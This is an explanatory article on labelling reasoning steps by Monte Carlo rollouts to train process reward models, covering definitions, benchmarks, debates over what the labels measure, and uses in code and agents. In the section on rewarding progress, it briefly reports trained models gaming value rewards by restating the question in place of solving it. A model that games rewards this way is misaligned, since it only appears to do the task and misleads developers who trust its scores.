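# Labelling reasoning steps automatically by completing them many times (Monte Carlo rollout labels)

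## Step grading and the idea of replacing the grader with completions

Rollout labelling produces training data for models that check mathematical reasoning. A language model solving a maths problem usually writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer, and developers want a second model that can score each step. Training that second model requires a large number of labelled steps. People labelled the first ones by hand. In rollout labelling, a program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and scores the step by how often the completions reach the known answer. Researchers also call this Monte Carlo estimation, the general name for estimating a quantity by random sampling.

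A *step* is one unit of a written solution, usually a line or a paragraph. A *prefix* is the question plus all the steps up to some point.

Many maths datasets include reference answers, so a script can easily check whether a solution's final answer is right. But a wrong final answer doesn't show where the error is. A solution with a sign slip in its ninth line gets the same mark as one that misread the question at the outset. Developers use these marks to train an *outcome reward model* (ORM), which scores a whole solution by whether its final answer is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty with this as a credit assignment problem. To generalise well, the ORM has to infer where each failed solution went wrong, and on hard problems, where most sampled solutions contain an error, one more "wrong" label adds little information.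 A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained with a target for every step, so it doesn't have to infer where the error is.

A solution can also contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer, in which case a check of the answer alone will pass it. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read 1,700 model-written solutions that all ended in the correct answer. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school word problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% of those to competition problems (the MATH dataset), and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the harder of two olympiad-level sets.

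For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed human annotators a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues had graders mark the steps of solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, and released the labels as PRM800K. Its filtered training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

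Both efforts needed a fair amount of quality control. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their data because some annotators agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues accepted only graders who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test, and kept mixing test questions into the work to detect graders whose work got worse. These checks add to the expense of wages, and harder problems require graders who know more mathematics.

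### Completing the solution instead of judging it

The substitute needs a problem with a reference answer, a written solution to label, and a *completer*, which is whatever language model does the finishing. The completer may or may not be the model that wrote the solution. The procedure for one solution goes like this:

1. Cut the solution after step $t$ and keep the prefix.
2. Have the completer continue from there to a final answer, $N$ times, with random sampling switched on so that the continuations differ. Each continuation is a *rollout*.
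3. Compare the $N$ final answers with the reference answer and count the matches.
4. Turn the count into a label for step $t$, then do the same for the next step.

At the last step nothing remains to complete, so the label there is just the ordinary answer check.

Write $a_1, \dots, a_N$ for the answers the rollouts reach and $a^*$ for the reference answer. The *soft label* is the success rate itself, the share of rollouts that get there:

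$$c_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The *hard label* is a yes or no:

$$h_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } c_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

A step gets a hard label of "correct" if even one of its $N$ completions reaches the right answer. This looks lenient, but the rule assumes that a completer should not be able to reason its way to the right answer from a flawed prefix, so one success shows that the prefix was sound. Completers sometimes do recover from a flawed prefix, and this is a major source of error in these labels.

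A figure in the 2024 conference version of *Math-Shepherd*, the paper that introduced both formulas, gives a worked example. A polynomial $p(x)$ of degree 4 is monic, meaning that its $x^4$ coefficient is 1, and has 1, 2 and 3 among its roots. The task is to find $p(0) + p(4)$, and the reference answer is 24.

The solution's first step writes $p(x) = (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-r)$, where $r$ is the unknown fourth root. This step is correct. From it, $p(0) = (-1)(-2)(-3)(-r) = 6r$ and $p(4) = 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 \cdot (4-r) = 24 - 6r$, so $p(0) + p(4) = 24$. The solution in the figure ends at 20, so an outcome check marks the whole solution 0, including the correct first step.

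A completer now finishes the solution three times, starting after that first step. The rollouts end in 24, 24 and 20. Two of the three match the correct answer, 24, so the soft label is 2/3 and the hard label is 1. The first step is therefore labelled correct, and the error must be in a later step.

To see how the method would find that fault, suppose the second step had dropped a sign and written $p(0) = -6r$ (this example is not in the figure). The sum is then $24 - 12r$, which depends on the unknown root, and the problem gives no value for that root. A completer that continues from this line cannot validly reach 24 unless it goes back and corrects the sign. If all three rollouts fail, both labels are 0. The hard label therefore drops from 1 at step one to 0 at step two, which places the error at step two without a person reading the solution or a model being asked whether the algebra is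 right.

### Where the idea comes from

Decades earlier, game programmers were already valuing board positions this way, by playing each one out to the end many times with random moves and averaging the results. In *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, Abramson and Korf (1987) defined the worth of a position as a player's expected payoff over random completions of the game. They tested this on Othello with neither program allowed to look ahead, and the sampling player won 48 games to 2 against one that used an expert's hand-made scoring function. The method has always needed a lot of computation. In these games, the sampling player frequently took as much as an hour over a single move, while its opponent never needed more than two seconds.

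In 2006, Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* combined these random playouts with a search tree that grows towards the better-looking moves, and his program Crazy Stone won a computer Go tournament with this method. The method was attractive for Go because it needed only the rules and the final score, whereas good scoring functions were hard to write by hand. Step grading is a similar problem because nobody has a formula for the quality of a line of reasoning, but the final answer is easy to check.

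*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, December 2023) applied the idea to reasoning steps and named Monte Carlo tree search as the inspiration. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". Using eight rollouts per step and no human graders, the team labelled around 440,000 solutions, nearly six times as many as in the PRM800K training set. In February 2024 a separate team, whose first two authors are also named Wang and Li, published much the same procedure, developed independently, in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They called it MiPS, for model-induced process supervision. They treat each line as a step, train on the soft label by default where the Math-Shepherd team trained on the hard one, and apply the method to short Python programs as well as to maths. In June 2024, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning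 in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which kept the label but reduced the computation needed to find errors. The method is still in ordinary use. According to *LeanPRM* (October 2026), step labels come mostly from human annotators or from sampled continuations.

Playouts suit games better than derivations. A good position in a game is one that tends to win, and playouts estimate that directly, if crudely. A step in a derivation is also true or false regardless of who continues from it, and completions don't measure that directly.

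### Why labelling usually stops at the first wrong step

Most step-labelled data has no useful labels after the first error in a solution. This practice began with human grading, and one reason for it is that later steps are harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that computes $x = 2$ when it should be $x = 3$. The following lines may apply every rule of algebra correctly to the wrong number, so graders could argue that they are right or that they are wrong. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, a 2024 paper on tutoring, teachers likewise mark only the first error in pupils' solutions to word problems, since later errors often stem from it.

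Lightman and colleagues had other reasons for stopping at the first mistake. One was to make a clean comparison between PRMs and ORMs. When labels stop there, both kinds of supervision carry the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping also limits the work for humans, because without an easy answer check, graders have to look for the first mistake anyway to determine whether a solution is correct. Neither reason shows that later labels are useless for training. Luo and colleagues nevertheless cite Lightman and colleagues for the view that labels up to the first mistake are sufficient, and build their method on that view.

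Rollouts give another reason to stop labelling at the first mistake. The completer reads the entire prefix, including any mistake, so the success rate at a later step reflects earlier errors as well as the quality of that step. A correct step eight that follows a fatal mistake in step four will probably score 0. If the completer notices and repairs the mistake, step eight may score well, but that score is no more informative about step eight. Stopping also saves computation. In a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step, stopping at a first zero in step four avoids 40 completions for steps five to nine.

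Datasets differ in how they treat the steps after the first error, so anyone who takes over a dataset should find out which rule its makers followed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) deletes every step after the first one labelled 0, to avoid confusing the model in training. Uesato and colleagues keep the later steps and mark them all incorrect, which fits their definition of the label as whether the steps *so far* are correct. *Math-Shepherd* and MiPS run rollouts at every step, so their raw labels can go from 0 back up to 1.

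*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) also counts every step after an incorrect one as incorrect. It attempts a formal definition of a correct step, which earlier work lacked, based on two axioms: a solution whose steps are all correct ends in the right answer, and a solution with any incorrect step ends in a wrong one. The expert judgements in *ProcessBench* seem to conflict with the second axiom, since the experts rejected a step in 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers.

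### Best-of-N and ProcessBench

Researchers judge the resulting reward models mainly by two tests, and they measure quite different things.

In *best-of-N*, a language model writes $N$ solutions to each test problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a script checks that solution's final answer. The result is the share of problems where the pick is right. $N$ was 8 in Zhang and colleagues, 256 in *Math-Shepherd*, and up to 1,860 in Lightman and colleagues. A PRM scores each step, so the tester also has to choose how to combine the step scores into one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, and *Math-Shepherd* took the lowest.

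A best-of-N result can be judged against a baseline and an upper limit. The baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the $N$ solutions and uses no reward model. The upper limit is the share of problems where at least one of the $N$ solutions is right. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, with eight solutions per problem, majority voting averages 66.2% over seven benchmarks and the upper limit is 74.7%, so a reward model can improve on majority voting by at most 8.5 points. The script checks only the final answer, so a chosen solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning counts as a success.

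*ProcessBench* directly tests how well a model can judge reasoning. It has 3,400 model-written solutions, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model under test must name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. At least three people with doctoral-level mathematics read each solution to provide the reference verdict. If the first three disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in up to two more readers, and they kept a solution only if three readers agreed. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions, which suggests how hard step grading is at this level.

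A PRM outputs scores rather than a step number, so testers set a threshold and take the first step that scores below it as the model's answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 on the benchmark.

The headline figure is called F1, though it is not the F1 of ordinary classification, which combines precision and recall. Let $A_{\text{flawed}}$ be the share of flawed solutions where the model names exactly the right step, and $A_{\text{flawless}}$ the share of flawless solutions that it passes as correct. Then

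$$F1 = \frac{2 \, A_{\text{flawed}} \, A_{\text{flawless}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{flawless}}}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A model that accepts every solution gets 100% on flawless solutions, 0% on flawed ones, and an F1 of 0. Zhang and colleagues report two less extreme cases. One of their models scores 53.1% on flawed solutions and 95.3% on flawless ones, which gives an F1 of 68.2. Another passes 95.0% of flawless solutions but finds the error in only 4.0% of flawed ones, so its F1 is 7.7, although the plain average of the two accuracies is 49.5.

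## What the label measures: chance of success, progress or validity

People call a reasoning step "good" in at least three senses. The step may leave the solution likely to succeed, it may make success more likely than it was one step earlier, or it may be true and follow from the previous steps. Rollouts measure the likelihood of success. How well they approximate the other two depends on the problem, the model that completes the solutions, and how the label will be used.

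Write $x$ for the question, $s_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ steps of a solution and $\mu$ for the completer. The *value* of a prefix is the probability that the completer finishes it correctly:

$$V_t^{\mu} = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x,\ s_{1:t},\ \mu \text{ continues})$$

$V_0$ is the value of the bare question, which is the completer's solve rate. $V_T$, the value after the last step, is just the answer check: 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The *advantage* of a step is the change it makes to the value:

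$$A_t^{\mu} = V_t^{\mu} - V_{t-1}^{\mu}$$

*Step validity* is whether the step is true and follows from what precedes it. The definition doesn't mention $\mu$.

Much of the literature uses notation from reinforcement learning, where the prefix is a "state", the next step is an "action", and $Q$ stands for the value after an action. Adding a particular step to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so the Q-value of a step is the value of the prefix that ends with it.

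Each rollout succeeds with probability $V$, so the success rate is an unbiased estimate of $V$. More rollouts make this estimate more precise, but they don't make it a better measure of validity. If a prefix contains an invalid step and its value is 0.9, the success rate over a thousand rollouts will still be close to 0.9.

The value also depends as much on the completer as on the text. A correct substitution in an olympiad problem might have a value of 0.8 for a strong model and 0.02 for a small one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with the human labels on a test subset of PRM800K. The F1 score (the ordinary one, not the *ProcessBench* version) ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. The highest score came from a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, while a general model with 32 billion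 got 0.55, so a bigger completer doesn't necessarily bring the labels closer to human grading.

### Four kinds of step

The quartic problem from *Math-Shepherd*, which has an unknown fourth root $r$ and a reference answer of 24, shows how the three meanings of the label differ. The values in the table are illustrative and assume a completer that solves the problem 60% of the time when given no reasoning steps.

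| Kind of step | Example | Valid? | Value before and after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and helpful | $p(x)=(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-r)$ | Yes | 0.6 → 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Valid but useless | "We need to find $p(0)+p(4)$." | Yes | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0 |
| Invalid and fatal | After the factorisation: "$p(0)=-6r$" | No | 0.9 → 0 | −0.9 |
| Invalid but harmless | After the factorisation: "The fourth root is $r=4$" | No | 0.9 → 1.0 | +0.1 |

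The choice of meaning matters mainly for steps that are neither helpful nor fatal errors. The restated question is valid because it is true, but it makes no progress. Its hard label is "correct" because the completer can still reach 24 from it.

A step that claims $r=4$, which nothing in the question supports, is a more serious problem for rollout labels. The $6r$ in $p(0)$ cancels the $-6r$ in $p(4)$, so the sum is 24 for every fourth root $r$. With $r=4$ the two terms are 24 and 0. A completer that uses this value can finish with plain arithmetic instead of carrying an unknown through the algebra, so the value can rise to 1 and the advantage can be positive. Unlike in self-correction, a rollout can reach the right answer without detecting or correcting the mistake, so running more rollouts will not reveal it.

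A teacher would still rightly mark the line wrong, because the same unsupported guess would give a wrong answer to a slightly different problem. Suppose the question also stated that $p(0)=12$, which forces $r=2$, and asked for $p(5)$. The right answer is $4\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 3 = 72$, but a solution that assumes $r=4$ gets 24.

Conversely, a prefix made entirely of correct steps can have a value near 0, as every prefix does on a problem far beyond the completer's ability.

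### Potential or correctness

*Math-Shepherd* defines a good step by its "potential", which is the value $V$. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) makes the same choice explicitly and defines a step's quality as the success probability of its prefix, rather than as an isolated correctness label. The paper's reason is that people use a PRM during search to judge whether a partial solution is worth continuing, before the rest of it exists.

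Zhang and colleagues disagree. They distinguish a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed, and they argue that training a PRM on rollout labels builds the principles of a value model into it. In their view, a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft label of 5/8 on a correct step is noise, and a PRM trained on many such labels gets worse at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. Xie and colleagues similarly consider correctness "an intrinsic property of the reasoning trajectory" that should not change with the model that completes the solution, and they count any departure from it in the labels as noise.

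Part of this dispute is about words, because a label can be a "false positive" only if it was supposed to measure validity. For someone who wants to know how often this completer will succeed from this step, 5/8 may be exactly right, and the label should depend on the completer. The $r=4$ example counts against *Math-Shepherd* only if the scores are meant for finding errors.

The name "PRM" is used both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventual success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) specifies in a footnote that it means the first, because other work means the second. Someone who downloads a PRM and reads a score of 0.9 can't tell from the name whether the step is probably correct or the solution will probably eventually succeed.

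Human labels also measure more than validity. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *DuaShepherd* that the PRM800K instructions reserved "positive" for steps that also moved the solution forward. They count neutral and positive steps together, which recovers something close to validity. Counting only the positive steps as good mixes in a human judgement of progress.

### Progress under a separate model

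In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead aim to help a particular model, the *base policy*, reach more right answers, either by searching over its steps or by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They consider a step reward good if it leads to more right answers. They note that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it discovers an answer, so rewarding correctness could discourage useful steps. They propose rewarding the advantage instead.

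Their objection to raw values comes from beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each with several candidate steps, and keeps only the highest-scoring results. In their example, the beam holds two prefixes. A candidate step from one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a candidate from the other raises it by 0.20. If the prefixes started at 0.55 and 0.25, the new values are 0.50 and 0.45. Ranking by value then favors the harmful step, because a step's value also reflects how promising its prefix already was, and the search may drop the prefix where it was making progress.

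It isn't obvious that this ranking is a mistake. A prefix at 0.50 really is likelier to end well than one at 0.45, if the completer takes over and finishes alone. The argument for progress depends on the search continuing to choose among steps, in which case it gains from keeping different routes open. Setlur and colleagues accept that the problem won't arise on every question, and that it disappears if the beam has unlimited room. They also keep the value in their score, which is

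$$V^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$$

where $\pi$ is the base policy, $\mu$ is a separate model they call the *prover*, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

The prover has to differ from the base policy (the model being trained), at least in reinforcement learning. The standard update already weights each step by its advantage under the base policy, since subtracting the value of the preceding prefix doesn't change the average update. If the prover were the same model, adding $\alpha$ times its advantage would multiply the average update by $1+\alpha$ without changing its direction.

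A very strong prover doesn't help much either. It can solve the problem from almost any prefix, so its success rate is near 1 both before and after a step, and the advantage is near 0 whether the step was useful or empty. Its raw values are harmful as rewards. When Setlur and colleagues used them this way, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it. A strong prover can still succeed after a restatement, so the restatement gets a reward near 1. A very weak prover fails from every prefix, so it also shows no difference between steps.

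A calculation shows why a middling prover separates steps best. Let the prover be "best of $K$": the base policy tries $K$ times from the prefix, and a perfect checker picks a right answer if there is one. Its value is

$$V^{(K)} = 1-(1-V)^K$$

If two candidate steps leave the base policy with success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, using $K=4$ raises these to 0.34 and 0.59, so the gap grows from 0.10 to about 0.25. With $K=32$ they become 0.97 and more than 0.99, and the gap shrinks to about 0.03. The paper's search experiments are consistent with this, since best-of-4 was the best prover for a base policy with 2 billion parameters, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32.

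The same formula gives the probability that a hard label from $K$ rollouts is 1. A hard label therefore behaves like a single noisy reading of the value under a much stronger completer, one that gets $K$ tries and a perfect checker. It still measures that completer's chance of success rather than whether the step is correct.

Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the base policy. The bound grows when the prover's advantages vary widely over the steps that the base policy proposes, and it shrinks when the prover and the base policy rank those steps in opposite ways. They call a prover *complementary* if its advantages vary widely and its ranking does not oppose the base policy's. The proof assumes exact knowledge of all the values and an idealised update rule, but they could test one of its predictions, that a weaker model can be a useful prover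 for a stronger one. In beam search with a base policy of 27 billion parameters, a prover with 9 billion worked better than one with 27 billion. In reinforcement learning, the prover with 2 billion worked best for base policies of both 2 and 9 billion.

Beam search with Setlur and colleagues' combined score was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions, but that comparison changes both the search method and the reward. In a closer test, against beam search with values alone, the combined score needed about an eighth of the computation. In reinforcement learning, it gave over 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. All of these results are for Gemma models on the MATH dataset, and they count right final answers. They don't show whether the rewarded steps were valid, which Setlur and colleagues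 never set out to ensure.

### Advantages add up to the outcome, and values do not

There is a tidier argument for advantages. Add them up over a complete solution and the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t^{\mu} = V_T^{\mu} - V_0^{\mu}$$

Total progress is $V_T - V_0$, where $V_T$ is the result of checking the final answer and $V_0$ is the completer's solve rate on the question. The model in training can't affect $V_0$, so training it to maximise total progress also maximises how often it answers correctly, whichever completer supplied the values.

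Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this into a theorem that allows for imperfect learning. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward that a model $\pi$ earns, $\pi^*$ the best possible model, $\hat\pi$ the trained one, and $H$ the number of steps. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward as an estimate of the advantage, and $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is how far training falls short of maximising that learned reward. $C$ is a coverage bound, meaning that no model may visit any pair of prefix and next step more than $C$ times as often as that pair occurs in the data used to estimate the error.

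Coverage is the weak point in applying the theorem to language models. Each state contains the entire text so far, so covering the states nearly amounts to covering whole solutions. Jia and colleagues note this for models that generate text token by token, and the ratio can grow exponentially with length. The theorem is good evidence that the advantage is the right target, but weaker evidence that a reward model learned from a finite set of solutions will stay accurate once training has moved the language model away from them.

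The theorem holds for any completer, which is consistent with the finding that some provers are useless. Rewards can be sound and still carry no more information than the answer check. For example, a completer that always fails has an advantage of 0 at every step except the last, where the advantage equals the outcome. A completer that succeeds from every unfinished solution has a value of 1 until the final answer, and the value drops to 0 if that answer is wrong.

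Values don't cancel in this way, so a model that maximises their sum can increase it by staying in promising positions. Ten restatements of the question, each with a value of 0.9, add 9 to the sum. Jia and colleagues prove that values can lead to the wrong behaviour even when the number of steps is fixed. Their counterexample has two choices and gives a reward only at the end. The first choice leads to $b$ or $c$. The second choice gives a reward of 1 or 0 at $b$, and 2/3 or 1/2 at $c$. The completer chooses $b$ first, and would make the worse second choice at either $b$ or $c$. Moving to $b$ therefore has a value of 0, and moving to $c$ has a value of 1/2.

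| Route, with the better second choice | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $b$ | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through $c$ | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A model trained on summed values goes to $c$ and gives up a third of the available reward. Summed advantages lead it to $b$.

Using advantage instead of value doesn't help a search that looks only one step ahead. Two steps from the same prefix always rank the same way by either measure, because the advantage subtracts the same number from both values. At the first choice, the advantages are 0 for $b$ and 1/2 for $c$, so the search picks $c$ with either measure. The choice of measure matters when a search compares steps from different prefixes, or when training adds rewards along a whole solution. The guarantee applies to the advantages themselves and doesn't automatically hold for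 yes-or-no labels made from them.

### Labels that combine the meanings

If correctness and value are different things, a model can learn both. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built BiRM, a language model with two output layers. One predicts correctness and learns from yes-or-no verdicts by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The other predicts value, and in the best version it learns from soft labels based on eight rollouts per step. The combined score is

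$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t)$$

where $g$ summarises the correctness of the steps so far, $h$ is the predicted value, and $\beta$ is a weight.

Chen and colleagues take the form from A\*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the distance travelled so far to the estimated distance remaining. The analogy is loose because both terms in A\* are in the same unit, whereas BiRM adds a judgement of past reasoning to a forecast and needs $\beta$ to put them on a common scale.

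A preliminary test in the BiRM paper supports the idea that correctness and value are different signals. On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in reasoning steps, a correctness model detected errors better early in a solution, a value model did better late, and BiRM beat both throughout. The value model's late advantage is plausible because near the end the completer has few chances left to recover from a bad prefix or go wrong after a good one. In best-of-$N$ tests with Qwen2.5-7B, BiRM averaged 68.3% over three datasets, against 66.3% for a correctness-only PRM.

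Wu and colleagues multiply the two predictions instead of adding them. For the claim that $r=4$, an accurate correctness output is near 0 and an accurate value output is near 1, so the product is near 0 and the step fails. In BiRM's sum, the high value partly offsets the low correctness output. Wu and colleagues justify the product by the chain rule of probability, but that rule requires the chance of success *given that the steps are correct*, and rollout labels give the chance of success from the prefix as it stands. The product is probably best treated as a useful score rather than a probability.

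Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, keep a single yes-or-no label but base it on relative progress. They had noticed that many incorrect steps still have success rates above 0, so the ordinary hard label passes them. Their label compares the estimated value after the step with the estimated value before it:

$$P_t = \frac{\hat V_t}{\hat V_{t-1}}, \qquad \text{label}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_t \ge 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

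For the first step, the ratio's denominator is the solve rate on the question alone. Once a success rate reaches 0, all later ones are set to 0. A step that lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.5 has a ratio of 0.56 and fails, though an ordinary hard label would pass it. A ratio is also stricter than a difference when success is rare. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 is five percentage points, but it halves the chance of success.

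Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of model on labels from several rules and tested each on *ProcessBench*:

| Rule for labelling a step correct | F1 |
|---|---|
| Success rate above 0 (hard label) | 73.2 |
| Difference of at least −0.5 (best of three thresholds) | 74.3 |
| Ratio of at least 0.5 | 73.5 |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 75.2 |
| Ratio of at least 1.0 | 72.3 |

The gains are small, and requiring real progress gives the worst results. Sampling error probably explains much of that poor performance. A valid step that makes no progress has a true ratio of 1, so its estimated ratio falls below 1 about half the time, and the strict rule then labels it as wrong. A threshold of 0.8 allows for some sampling error and still catches large drops.

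The relative rule can't catch the $r=4$ claim, because a rise from 0.9 to 1.0 gives a ratio of only 1.11. Zhao and colleagues have a separate safeguard that might catch it. They ask a language model to judge the steps and discard any solution where one of its verdicts differs from the rollout label, which removes about 51% of the candidates.

### Which meaning suits which use

For finding errors, the label should mean validity. Rollouts can only approximate validity, and they do so best where a mistake nearly always ruins the final answer. The two outputs of the *DuaShepherd* model show how much the meanings can differ in practice. On *ProcessBench*, the correctness output scored an average F1 of 59.0 and the value output 27.2. An output that is poor at finding errors can evidently still be decent at selecting solutions with the right answer. When used to pick one of 64 solutions to each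 MATH problem, the value output scored 82.4% to the correctness output's 80.4% on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and 56.0% to 62.6% on solutions by DeepSeekMath.

The value is best suited to search. Its dependence on the completer matters much less there, provided that the completer resembles the model doing the search. A much stronger completer will give high labels to prefixes that the searching model can't finish. When the beam is narrow and candidates come from different prefixes, it is reasonable to add a bonus for progress, and the experiments by Setlur and colleagues support doing so.

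In reinforcement learning, the advantage is a safer reward than the raw value when it is computed with a prover of moderate strength and combined with a check on the final answer. Rewarding raw values encourages the model to pad its solutions with harmless text. But advantages only measure progress toward a correct final answer, so a model that guesses $r=4$ and arrives at 24 still gets full reward. A developer who also wants sound reasoning needs a separate signal for validity, either from human graders or from a model that evaluates the step itself.

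## Choosing the questions and the model that completes them

Rollout labelling works only on questions whose answers a program can check. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step produces more than 70 outcomes, and grading them by hand would save no work over grading the ten steps directly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs questions paired with reference answers, so it doesn't extend to open-ended tasks without further work.

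Each question needs a checkable outcome and a difficulty that suits the model completing it. The model fails to reach the correct answer even from valid steps when the question is too hard, and can recover from wrong steps when it is too easy.

### What can serve as the outcome

The method needs little change for maths problems with images. *MM-PRM* (2025) starts from 10,000 school-level problems, each with an image that matters to the question and a single checkable answer. The completer receives the image along with the prefix, and the final answer is checked in the same way as for text problems. The team generated about 747,000 step labels from these problems. They trained on soft labels because a step with sound logic may still have a low success rate if the image is hard to read.

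Half of those problems are multiple-choice, which makes hard labels less reliable. If a prefix is so wrong that the completer just guesses among four options, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts picks the right answer is $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90%, so the wrong step nearly always passes. With a true-or-false question, it passes more than 99% of the time. For this reason, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones in *Athena*, another project on image-based reasoning. Soft labels suffer less, but guessing among four options still gives wrong steps a score of about 0.25.

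The answer checker makes mistakes too. In *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark of answer checking in maths and the sciences, Math-Verify, the rule-based checker used for *Athena*, agreed with experts on whether a final answer matched the reference about 68% of the time. The benchmark covers selected samples from several subjects, so the figure for plain numerical answers could be much higher. Still, if a checker rejects a correct answer because of its format, it does so for completions from every step, and the labels then mark the first step as wrong when it isn't.

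A wrong reference answer is worse, because only rollouts that reach that same wrong answer are marked correct. Ding, Shi and colleagues (*SCAN*, 2025) found that adding some synthetic maths problems to their data made their reward model significantly worse. They suspect that many of those problems had no solution or had a wrong reference answer.

For code, unit tests replace the reference answer. A unit test runs the program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. *ReCode* (2025) calls such tests a natural source of verification. According to the summary in *RM -RF* (2026), the CodePRM system collects reasoning steps, the code they lead to and the pass or fail result, then trains a model to score each step.

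Code also allows a check that written maths doesn't, because a single step can often be run on its own. *CodeTool* (2025), which deals with programs that call outside tools, gives each step two rewards. The first depends on whether the step's code runs and makes a valid request. The second uses executed rollouts to estimate how much the step helps to finish the task. A step can easily earn the first reward and not the second, for example by calling the wrong tool correctly.

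Tests are not always available. *ReMCTS* (2026), a search method for code generation, treats unit tests as the strongest evidence where they exist. Its reward gives a weight of 0.6 to the share of visible tests passed, and 0.2 each to whether the program executes and to a review of its meaning. Where there are no tests, it relies on weaker evidence, such as execution and consistency of the interface, and leaves out the missing test score instead of counting it as a failure. The same rule is worth using when labelling steps, because otherwise every step of an untested problem will look wrong. Labels made without tests will still be less reliable, since a program can run without errors and compute the wrong thing.

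For agents, which are language models that act in an environment such as a website, the outcome is whether they complete the task. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines the value of an action as the expected probability of future success, the same quantity that maths rollouts estimate. *AgentRM* (2025) estimates this value by running several complete attempts from a given state and averaging the environment's final rewards. Its training tasks come from simulations of an online shop (Webshop), household chores (Alfworld) and science experiments (Sciworld).

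An agent's actions can have random effects, as *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) points out, while adding a line to a derivation always has the same effect. The success rate of agent rollouts therefore averages over randomness in the environment as well as variation in the completer. Restarting an agent halfway through a task also requires restoring the environment to its state at that point, whereas restarting a derivation only requires copying the text. Restoring the environment is easy in a simulator but may be impossible on a live website where the agent has just placed an order.

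*PRO-CUA* (2026), which trains agents to use a computer through its screen, avoids the second problem by giving up rollouts. The agent proposes several actions at each state without executing them, because repeated browser interaction is resource-intensive. Another model uses the screenshot, task and history to judge whether each action would advance the task. So even a task with a fully checkable outcome can be poorly suited to rollout labelling if reaching that outcome hundreds of times takes too many resources.

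The method does not apply to open-ended writing. A developer could have a language model grade each finished essay, but the grader's mistakes would carry over into the step labels, and it would be simpler to have the model grade the steps directly.

Written proofs are unsuitable for a different reason. A proof question already states its conclusion, so nearly every rollout will end with the right last line, whether or not the steps before it are valid. Those steps are what the labels were supposed to judge. *Athena* removed proof problems from its data. Proofs in a formal language are an exception, since a proof checker can accept or reject the finished proof without a reference answer.

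### Questions beyond the completer's ability

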